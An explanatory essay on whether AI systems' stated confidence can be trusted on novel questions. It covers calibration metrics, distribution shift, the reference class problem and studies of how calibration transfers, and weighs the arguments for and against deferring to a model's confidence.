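# Can AI confidence be trusted in novel situations?

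## Calibration, and why it belongs to a set of questions

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it is calibrated at that level when rain falls on about seventy of them. Researchers hold AI systems to the same standard. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, can attach a probability to each answer, and it is calibrated when, for example, about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% likely to be right are right.

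That probability is the system's *confidence*, the chance it assigns to an answer being right or an event happening. In an LLM, confidence can take several forms. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model computes internally for each piece of text, the figure it writes when asked how sure it is, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while its written ones are poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Most users see only the text, so the written figure usually matters when they decide whether to rely on an answer.

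People most want to rely on an AI system's stated confidence when they cannot judge the answer themselves, for instance about an unprecedented event or an open research problem. But a system's reputation for calibration comes from its *track record*, its answers to other questions that have been scored against the *ground truth*, or correct answer. Researchers disagree about how far a track record supports *deference*, which means adopting a system's answer, or its stated confidence, in place of one's own judgment. Some argue that no record can justify deference in a new kind of case. Adopting the answer and believing the confidence are separate decisions. A doctor who correctly identifies a rare disease one time in five does well to adopt the diagnosis of a system that gets it right one time in three, but she would make a serious mistake if she believed the system's stated confidence of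 90%.

### Measuring the gap

Measuring calibration takes two inputs for each answer: a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer was right. The usual procedure sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, the share of answers that were right. The mean calibration error, which the literature calls expected calibration error or ECE, averages these gaps and gives each bin a weight according to its size:

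$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, and $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a system gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 answers at 60%, of which 55% are right. Its mean calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

A second version squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so that large gaps count for more. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, define this root-mean-square calibration error as

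$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left(\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right)^2}$$

For the same 1,000 answers it comes to about 0.084. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a very difficult test for AI models, uses this version, so its "calibration error" can't be compared directly with an ECE from another study. Both numbers also depend on the size of the bins. As Nguyen and O'Connor point out, bins that are too large make calibration look better than it is, and bins that are too small make it look worse.

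A system can have a low calibration error and still perform poorly. Nguyen and O'Connor trained two simple classifiers to guess whether a tweet had contained a smiley. They did about equally well (73.8% and 72.9% on a standard accuracy measure), but the slightly better one had more than twice the calibration error (0.105 against 0.041). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong but has a calibration error of zero, because it attaches 0% confidence to everything it produces.

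Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of results on capability and safety but none on calibration. They say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Calibrated but uninformative

If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a weather service that announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. But its forecasts are useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because they only repeat the *base rate*, the overall frequency of the event. An LLM can do the same thing by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, classify this as the weakest form of calibration.

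What the base-rate forecaster lacks is *discrimination*, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it out with ties counting as half a win:

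$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

where $C^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $C^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A forecaster with constant confidence ties every time and gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Perfect separation gives 1. Since only the order counts, a system can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. One that attaches 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, and anyone who took the 98% at face value would be in trouble.

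Current LLMs fall well short of perfect separation. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant also withholding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. These figures are simulated, and the exact loss would depend on how a real model's confidence is distributed, but they suggest how little good calibration alone can help someone decide whether to trust a particular answer.

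The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes in both properties at once. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts Brier's observation that forecasters could not "game" his score. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. A score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability is called a *proper scoring rule*. ECE is not one, because a system can push it towards zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence.

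Statisticians also split the Brier score into parts. In the form that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives, with answers in bins,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

where $p_k$ is the average forecast in bin $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is how often the event happened in that bin, and $\bar{y}$ is the base rate. The opening term is the squared calibration error. The middle term, *resolution*, measures how far the bins differ from the base rate, and it lowers the score. What remains is the uncertainty of the event itself.

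The service that always announces 30% has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another service announces 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at exactly those rates. This service is also calibrated, and its forecasts also average 30% over the year, but its resolution is 0.12, so it scores 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen language models, and five did worse than the uninformative forecaster. This forecaster is right a quarter of the time and always states 25% confidence, which gives it a score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

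### A record of 1,000 answers

All of these measures are averages over a collection of questions. As Nguyen and O'Connor note, the frequencies in the formulas stand for frequencies in the population the questions came from. That population, with the relative frequency of each kind of question in it, is the *distribution*. A calibration figure therefore describes a system on a particular distribution. This is easy to forget because people tend to talk about a "well-calibrated model" as if calibration were a property of the model alone.

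An invented record makes the dependence visible. A system gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence. Most are on familiar questions and a few are on novel ones:

| Kind of question | Answers | Stated confidence | Share right | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 90% | 93% | 883.5 |
| Novel | 50 | 90% | 33% | 16.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 900 |

(The half answers come from using round percentages.) The system is underconfident by 3 points on the 950 familiar questions and overconfident by 57 points on the 50 novel ones. The record as a whole still looks perfect, with 900 of 1,000 right and a calibration error of zero, because the two errors cancel exactly (950 × 3 = 50 × 57).

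Now suppose that half of the questions become novel while the system stays the same. Its accuracy falls to the average of 93% and 33%, which is 63%, but it still states 90% confidence in every answer. The calibration error rises from zero to 0.27, and the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.31. If $w$ is the share of novel questions, accuracy is $0.93 - 0.60w$, which equals the stated 90% only when $w$ is 5%, the share in the original record. For someone with a novel question, the relevant accuracy is 33% whatever the value of $w$.

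Anyone who had marked the 50 novel questions as novel could have found the problem. With 50 answers, the sampling error on that 33% is about 7 points, much smaller than the 57-point gap. Sorting the questions by kind raises the measured calibration error of the same record from zero to 0.057, or to 0.13 in the root-mean-square version. The difficulty is knowing which groups to look at. For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a chosen grouping of cases, and they connect the choice to the reference class problem in philosophy. Any single case belongs to many groups, and its chance of being right looks different in each.

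Better discrimination would also have helped. If the system had assigned 93% confidence to the familiar questions and 33% to the novel ones, it would have stayed calibrated under any mix of the two. Its Brier score on the original record would have improved only slightly, from 0.090 to 0.073, but the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart makes a very large difference once the mix changes.

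Cancellation of this kind occurs in real models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, trained a method to find regions of similar questions where a model's confidence is consistently too high or too low, and applied it to twelve LLMs on four benchmarks. Some of the 48 model-benchmark combinations had a fairly uniform bias. In 18 of the 48, the calibration error in the worse of the regions found was at least 0.06 above the overall error, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. These were base models, which haven't had the training that turns a model into an assistant, so the figures may not apply to the chatbots people use.

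A stricter standard called multicalibration requires calibration within many overlapping groups as well as overall. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) adopts it because a score that is perfectly calibrated over a whole distribution can be very badly calibrated for some groups. But somebody has to specify the groups beforehand, and a new kind of question is unlikely to be among them.

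Unfamiliarity doesn't always produce overconfidence like the 57-point gap in the invented record. In *ConfidenceBench*, nearly all models were well calibrated on mathematics and miscalibrated mainly on questions that the test's designers considered unknowable. On those questions, they tended to default to 25% confidence, although they were right far more often than that.

### How new questions differ from old ones

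A question is *off-distribution* when it comes from a different population than the data used to train the system or measure its calibration. This can happen in several ways, which differ in how much of the system's earlier record still applies.

The mildest is a changed mix of known cases. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic changes of data, describe a distribution as a weighted sum of domains:

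$$P = \sum_{d} q_d\,P_d$$

Each $P_d$ is one kind of case, such as satellite images from one continent, and $q_d$ is its share of the mix. When the mix changes, only the shares change. A model that identified land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its overall accuracy depends on where the images come from. If we know the accuracy on each kind and the new shares, we can calculate the new overall accuracy as a weighted average, which is how the change from 90% to 63% was calculated.

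*Covariate shift* is the wider term for changes in the mix of questions a model receives, while the right answer to each stays the same. It includes changes in the form of the questions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a model called Laya on the same texts in capital letters, a change that a human reader would barely notice. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and mean calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted to the clean text brought the error down to 0.169, while one fitted to the capitalized text brought it down to 0.116. The correction fitted to old data therefore achieved about 63% of the reduction achieved by the one fitted to the altered text.

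In *concept shift*, the relation between question and answer changes. If a new budget changes the top rate of income tax, last year's right answer to a question about that rate becomes wrong, even though the wording of the question is the same. The equivalent for events that unfold over time is a *regime change*, after which a process no longer follows its earlier pattern. Reweighting does not help here, because the 93% on familiar questions is itself out of date. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes concept shift from *label shift*, in which the answers change in frequency but the cases behind each answer look the same as before, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

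A model may also meet classes that were absent from its training, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls *semantic shift*. Here the old record fails in a more basic way, which Chen and Xia (2026) set out mathematically in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Where new cases fall outside the range of the old data, the old relation between question and answer is undefined, so any value assigned to it is arbitrary and no amount of old data can settle it.

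If the invented record had contained no novel questions, accuracy on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. In a new set where half the questions were novel, overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 46.5% to 96.5%. Chen and Xia address this by matching each new case with similar old ones and comparing the answers. Their method gives usable estimates, but it needs some labelled answers from the new domain and assumes that a model's output does not change abruptly between similar cases.

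The boundary between a changed mix and an unseen kind is not sharp. Koh and colleagues mention domains that appear in the old data, but only very rarely. Many of the cases people worry about lie in the *tail*, the extreme and rarely observed end of a range of outcomes, where the record contains a few examples rather than none.

### Three settings where scored cases are scarce

Forecasts of unprecedented events, such as a record heatwave or a new pandemic, can be scored once the date has passed, but there are too few comparable events to measure calibration precisely. With ten comparable events and a true success rate of 90%, the sampling error on the observed rate is about 9 points, so ten events are too few to distinguish a forecaster who deserves 90% from one who deserves 80%. A hundred events would reduce the error to 3 points, but events with that many precedents would not be unprecedented.

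Answers to open research questions can be checked, but checking is often slow and expensive. A proof may take specialists weeks to read, and a proposed drug needs a trial. Researchers who want results sooner use other models to grade the answers. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave AI systems 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science to prove, and had three separate runs of an LLM vote on each proof. One of the researchers also read ten of the accepted proofs and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but a sample of ten leaves much uncertainty about the error rate. If one in four accepted proofs were wrong, ten random picks would still all be correct about one time in eighteen.

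Tasks beyond human ability may have no competent checker. Yona and colleagues observe that users find model output harder to verify as it becomes more sophisticated. When no one can verify it, the right-or-wrong judgments used in every formula above are missing, so no one can compute a calibration error. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) tries to do without those judgments by transferring calibration from a weaker model to a stronger one. The transfer can only be as good as the weaker model's own calibration on the questions at hand, and on tasks that people cannot check, that calibration would also have to be taken on trust.

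## The case against deference: the record does not sample the new case

If calibration belongs to a set of questions, a good record on one set may give no reason to trust a system on a question from outside it. Critics of deference start from this point. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. A record of calibration is an average over the kinds of question that people have scored.
2. This average supports a conclusion about a new question only if we have good reason to think that the scored questions resemble it in whatever makes the system right or wrong.
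3. For a novel question, the record contains few or no scored cases of the same kind, so it cannot supply that reason.
4. The system's own confidence cannot supply it either, because the reliability of that confidence is what we are trying to establish.
5. The record therefore gives us no good reason to defer to the system's confidence on a novel question.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a version of this argument about human forecasters in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine someone who is very good at predicting elections announcing, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because an alien landing is too unlike an election for the forecaster's skill to carry over.

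The argument is about stated confidence. Someone could accept all of it and still adopt a system's answer, if the alternatives were worse.

### Predicting new cases from old ones

Few people dispute the first premise. The invented record of 1,000 answers illustrates it, because that record looked perfect overall but was 57 points overconfident on novel questions. The premise about resemblance needs more care, because a standard method uses old answers to predict performance on a new mix of questions.

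Let $c(x)$ be the system's confidence on question $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average gap between accuracy and confidence on the new questions is

$$E_{\text{new}}[\,y - c(x)\,] = E_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,(y - c(x))\,], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The weight $w(x)$ is how common a question is in the new population divided by how common it is in the old one. If a kind of question makes up 5% of the old cases and 20% of the new ones, each old answer of that kind counts four times. The formula is exact if a given question has the same chance of a right answer as before and every kind of question in the new population also occurs in the old one.

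If a kind of question never occurred in the old data, $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. Accuracy on such questions could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, so if they make up a share $u$ of the new questions, the overall gap is uncertain by $u$. For a single question of an unseen kind, $u$ is 1, and the old data don't narrow the gap's possible range at all.

Rare kinds cause a milder version of the problem. A few heavily weighted answers then dominate the estimate, and statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size:

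$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If novel questions rise from 5% to 50% of all questions, as they did in the invented example, the 1,000 old answers provide only about as much information as 190 answers drawn from the new mix.

A cleverer method might seem able to get around this. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has old questions with their answers, and new questions without answers. They considered three assumptions that might make learning succeed:

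- The old and new questions are similar.
- Some available model has a low error rate on both.
- The right answer to any given question stays the same (covariate shift).

They proved that without either the first or the second assumption, the remaining two do not guarantee success. This holds for every learning method that has no answers from the new population. They also showed that reweighting can backfire. Some pairs of tasks look identical in the data available to the learner, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other. The formula above still holds because it assumes that we know the weight of every question and have enough old answers to cover them all. But covering them all can take a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows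 without limit as the range of possible questions grows. But they also found that in some settings most of these examples can be new questions without answers, which are usually easy to collect.

A bound that Tian (2024) presents in the course slides *Lecture 2* shows where the old data stops helping. With high probability, a model $\hat{h}$ trained on $n$ old examples satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}}(\hat{h}) \;\le\; \min_h R_{\text{old}}(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} + D + d_{TV}$$

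Here $R$ is the error rate, $C$ is a constant, $V$ measures how flexible the class of models is, $D$ is how far the right answers differ between the two populations of questions, and $d_{TV}$ is the distance between those populations. Adding old examples shrinks only the square-root term. If the two populations have no questions in common, $d_{TV}$ reaches its maximum of 1, and the bound is then at least 1, so it holds for any model.

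These results are about error rates, but the reasoning extends to calibration. If two tasks produce the same data but have different answers, nobody can tell from the data how well a system's confidence fits either one. The results show only that old data cannot guarantee good performance on new cases, not that performance will be bad. Calibration may well carry over, and how often it does is an empirical question.

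### How many scored cases are enough

Whether a novel question has too few scored cases behind it depends on how many we need, and that number is sometimes surprisingly small. Suppose a system states 90% confidence on a new kind of question, and we worry that its accuracy is only 70%. We score 20 independent cases and reject the 90% claim if five or more answers are wrong. A system with 90% accuracy would fail this test about 4% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy about 76% of the time.

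Statisticians usually ask for a false alarm rate of at most 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real problem. To tell an accuracy of $p_0$ from a lower accuracy $p_1$ by this standard, the approximate number of cases is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

For 90% against 70%, this gives 19.3, or about 20 cases. (An exact calculation gives 25, because the number of wrong answers has to be a whole number.) For 99% against 97%, the approximation gives 236, or about 240. The second comparison matters just as much in practice, because a 3% error rate means three times as many errors as a 1% error rate.

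Sometimes the record contains no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is roughly $3/n$, which is the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible. Thirty flawless cases are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. It takes about 300 flawless cases to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

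All of these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. Twenty forecasts about the same epidemic may all depend on one assumption about how the disease spreads, and if that assumption is wrong, most will fail together. The twenty forecasts may therefore count as little more than one case in the formula.

The premise is weaker than it looks for everyday claims, because a couple of dozen scored answers can expose gross overconfidence on a new kind of question. After that, the record includes that kind of question. The premise is much stronger for claims of very high reliability and for events that come one at a time.

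### Which cases count as similar

To count the similar cases, we have to decide which cases are similar, and each way of grouping them can give a different probability. This is the *reference class problem* again. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise even for accounts that don't define probability as a frequency, although philosophers have often treated it as a problem only for those that do.

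Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate the problem in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten were Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three were Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we class him with the scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians. The most specific class would be Canadian scouts, but Alfred is the only one, so there is no data on that class.

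An AI system's forecast about a new virus raises the same question. The forecast belongs with the system's medical answers, its other forecasts, and its other claims at 90% confidence. The system's accuracy may differ among these groups, and we can't tell from the record alone which accuracy to use.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. If two models both fit the available data but disagree about many cases, the outcomes of those cases will show that at least one model is wrong there, and its developers can correct it. Two models therefore cannot stay equally well supported while disagreeing about a large share of cases. This works well for something like hospital readmissions, where thousands of outcomes arrive every month. But it requires outcomes for the disputed cases, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for an individual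 prediction.

### What a calibrated record says about the forecaster

A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject, so a long, well-calibrated record doesn't prove that an AI system has a good sense of how much it knows. This weakens the argument that such a record might show a general ability, which should carry over to new questions without our having to find similar cases.

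In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra describe forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule will lose, because the opponent can make it rain whenever the rule gives a forecast below 50% and keep it dry on all other days. Oakes (1985) had already given a similar strategy, which sets the chance of rain so that it never matches the forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can bring the stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

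One method uses no knowledge of the weather except a tally of how often it rained after each forecast. The forecaster uses only the levels 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Suppose it has rained on 36% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 34% of the days with a 40% forecast, so the lower forecast has been too low and the higher one too high. The forecaster picks one of these two levels at random. If it rains, a 40% forecast reduces the error at that level, while a 30% forecast increases the error at its level. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With the right odds between the two levels, the expected effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains, so large errors can't build up. The forecaster can always find either two neighbouring levels like this or a level with no error, because a 0% forecast can never be too high and a 100% forecast can never be too low.

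Foster and Hart (2023) note that this result casts doubt on calibration as a test of forecasters. A forecaster can pass that test and still be uninformative, like the weather service that always announces the base rate. The result shows that calibration by itself is poor evidence of a general ability that would extend to other subjects. An AI system that combines low calibration error with a good Brier score has still shown real knowledge of the questions on its record. The Foster and Vohra result does not account for that knowledge, and there is no reason to think that language models become calibrated by this method. The method also requires the outcome after each forecast, so it offers no help with a single new case.

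The premise that a system cannot vouch for its own confidence has support from an older result. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who is *coherent*, which means that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability. Each day this forecaster learns the latest outcome and makes a forecast for the next day. We then test the forecasts on any selection of days we like, as long as we decide whether to include a day before we know its outcome. If $p_k$ is the share of the selected days up to day $k$ on which the event happened, and $\pi_k$ is the average forecast on those days, then

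$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

as the number of selected days grows. The forecaster assigns this a probability of one. In other words, a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, and no amount of evidence to the contrary can change that. Dawid considered this a serious problem for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out how little coherence requires. Somebody who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is perfectly coherent.

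Language models are not coherent in this strict sense, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It still suggests giving little weight to a system's assurance that its confidence is reliable, because even an ideally consistent forecaster would give that assurance whether or not it was true. Dawid recommended treating any forecasting system as provisional, as people do with a system for medical diagnosis, which they use while it seems to work and modify or discard once its predictions clearly conflict with outcomes. This is sensible advice, but it only protects people who learn the outcomes.

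### The probability of extinction from AI

Narayanan and Kapoor apply these ideas to estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They describe three ways forecasters could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. Forecasters could use past frequencies, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough. They could calculate the probability from a theory, but no good theory of the subject exists. Or they could rely on their own judgment and point to their track record.

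Judgments of this kind vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't resolve such disagreements, partly because scores hardly change when a forecaster overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never states a probability below 1%. They calculate that showing which forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

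These totals depend heavily on having the two forecasters predict different events. If both predict the same events, luck affects them about equally, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a test of only rare events could be much smaller. If somebody keeps stating 1% for events that are really one in a million, about 300 scored cases with no occurrences would be good evidence of overestimation. The scoring rules are therefore a smaller obstacle than the essay suggests, and the main obstacle is that nobody has 300 scored events that resemble extinction from AI.

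Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities in public policy, where governments owe people an explanation for burdensome restrictions, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic activity. They also accept that a forecaster's good record on AI milestones, such as scores on particular benchmarks, is evidence that the forecaster will predict other milestones well.

### What happens to calibration when the data change

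Researchers have directly tested whether models stay calibrated when the data changes. The classic study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), predates the era of chatbots. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained neural networks on images, text and online advertising records, then measured their calibration on increasingly altered data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity.

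The study compared several ways of producing confidence. *Temperature scaling* adjusts all of a trained network's confidences with a single correction, fitted to a separate set of scored examples. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, that start from different random settings. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They show the quartiles of each method's calibration error (ECE) across all the distorted versions of the test set.

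| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but on a quarter of the distorted versions its calibration error was 0.18 or more. On the advertising data it was worse than no adjustment, with a median error of 0.113 rather than 0.097. Better calibration on the original data usually did not lead to better calibration on altered data. Ensembles held up best overall, although their calibration deteriorated too.

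The networks did even worse on kinds of input absent from their training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mix that included 60 new classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

This supports the critics' argument and makes it more precise, since calibration got worse gradually as the changes grew. But the networks were small, each was trained for one task, and most of the changes were artificial, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current language models.

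A more recent study found that calibration mostly carried over to new cases, with a few large exceptions. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined a program that monitors an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) and predicts whether it will succeed. Long runs are expensive, so developers could use the program to stop a run early once its confidence in the result reaches a threshold, set at 95% in this study. The study used data from ten agents working on the same 500 software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified.

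In the main test, Cao trained the predictor on eight agents, applied it to the other two, and repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. He measured how far the predictor's confidence exceeded its accuracy for each new agent, after correcting for how often that agent succeeds. The median difference between the two new agents was 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success and 3.9 points for predictions of failure. Both were below the 5-point threshold he had set in advance for identifying a broad problem.

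But two errors persisted in every usable pairing. The predictor was about 14 points overconfident when it predicted success for gpt-5-mini, and about 11 points overconfident when it predicted failure for claude-opus-4.6. In an earlier test without the correction, it stopped 235 gpt-5-mini runs with an average confidence of about 97% that they would succeed, but only 78% did. Across all ten agents, predictions of success were overconfident by only 2 points on average, so someone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

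There are good reasons to be careful with these results. This is a single-author preprint, and the correction uses each agent's actual success rate, which nobody would know for a truly new agent. The main test also compares new agents with each other, so it could miss an error that they all share. One agent, gemini-3-pro, had a success recorded on every task, so all 25 of the predictor's confident predictions of failure for it were wrong. Cao left this agent out of the main counts as a degenerate case. That may be the right way to treat an oddity in the data, but the critics are worried about agents that are unlike all the others. On a second benchmark, the predictor made no confident predictions of success for gpt-5-mini, and its 45 predictions of failure for claude-opus-4.6 were too few to show whether the error persisted. Finally, the tasks stayed the same and only the agents were new,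 which is a fairly mild kind of novelty.

### Does the argument forbid all induction?

The most common objection to the critics' argument is that it would rule out learning anything from experience, because every new case differs from the old ones in some way. The next patient to take an approved drug was not in the trial, and tomorrow's weather will not exactly match any past day's. If a record supported conclusions only about the cases already in it, we would have no more reason to trust bridges and doctors than to trust an AI system.

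The best answer is that the argument requires a good reason to expect resemblance, and such reasons come in degrees. We trust the drug because the patient's body works much like the bodies of the people in the trial. Scientists can even estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any whose impact they have observed because, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain, they have data on thousands of small impacts and a physical model that relates an asteroid's size to how often one that large hits the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class for extinction from AI "a matter of degree, not kind." On this view, a track record supports conclusions about cases beyond it, but the support weakens as the cases become less similar and as we understand less about why the system was right before.

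This answer saves the argument from absurdity, but if resemblance is a matter of degree, the conclusion that the record gives *no* good reason to trust the system's confidence is too strong for most new questions. The answer also lets us count as evidence how well the system's calibration held up when it met unfamiliar kinds of question in the past. Each of those occasions is a single case, however many answers it involved, so the sample is small. If a system had stayed calibrated in ten new fields out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. We would also have to judge whether the eleventh field is more like the first ten than gemini-3-pro was like the other nine agents.

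## The case for deference: a broad record and no better adviser

Someone can accept that a track record counts for less as cases become less similar, and still argue for deference. AI systems have answered scored questions in so many fields that few new questions are new in every respect, and some of those scored questions were about events that had not yet happened. A person who doesn't rely on the system has to rely on something else, usually human judgment, which has a poor record on hard and unfamiliar questions. On this view, a person facing a novel case should defer to the system unless a better adviser is available.

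### New questions with familiar parts

Most new situations combine things that have happened before. A trade dispute over a newly invented product has no exact precedent, but it involves tariffs, elections and lobbying, which all have long histories. If a system has handled the parts well, with confidence that matched its accuracy, that record is evidence about how it will handle the combination. Researchers can test part of this idea by training a model's confidence on one kind of question and checking how well it matches accuracy on another.

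In an early test at the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained a language model to predict the chance that it would answer a question correctly (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). They had it answer each of many trivia questions 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. A second version also learned from arithmetic, programming and LAMBADA, a test of completing passages of text. Neither version learned from GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table shows how well the predictions separated questions the model could answer from those it could not (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

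| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained only on trivia did better than chance on everything, so some ability to recognize answerable questions carried over. But its predictions on new kinds of question were often badly calibrated, and mostly too low. On LAMBADA they were so uniformly low that the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

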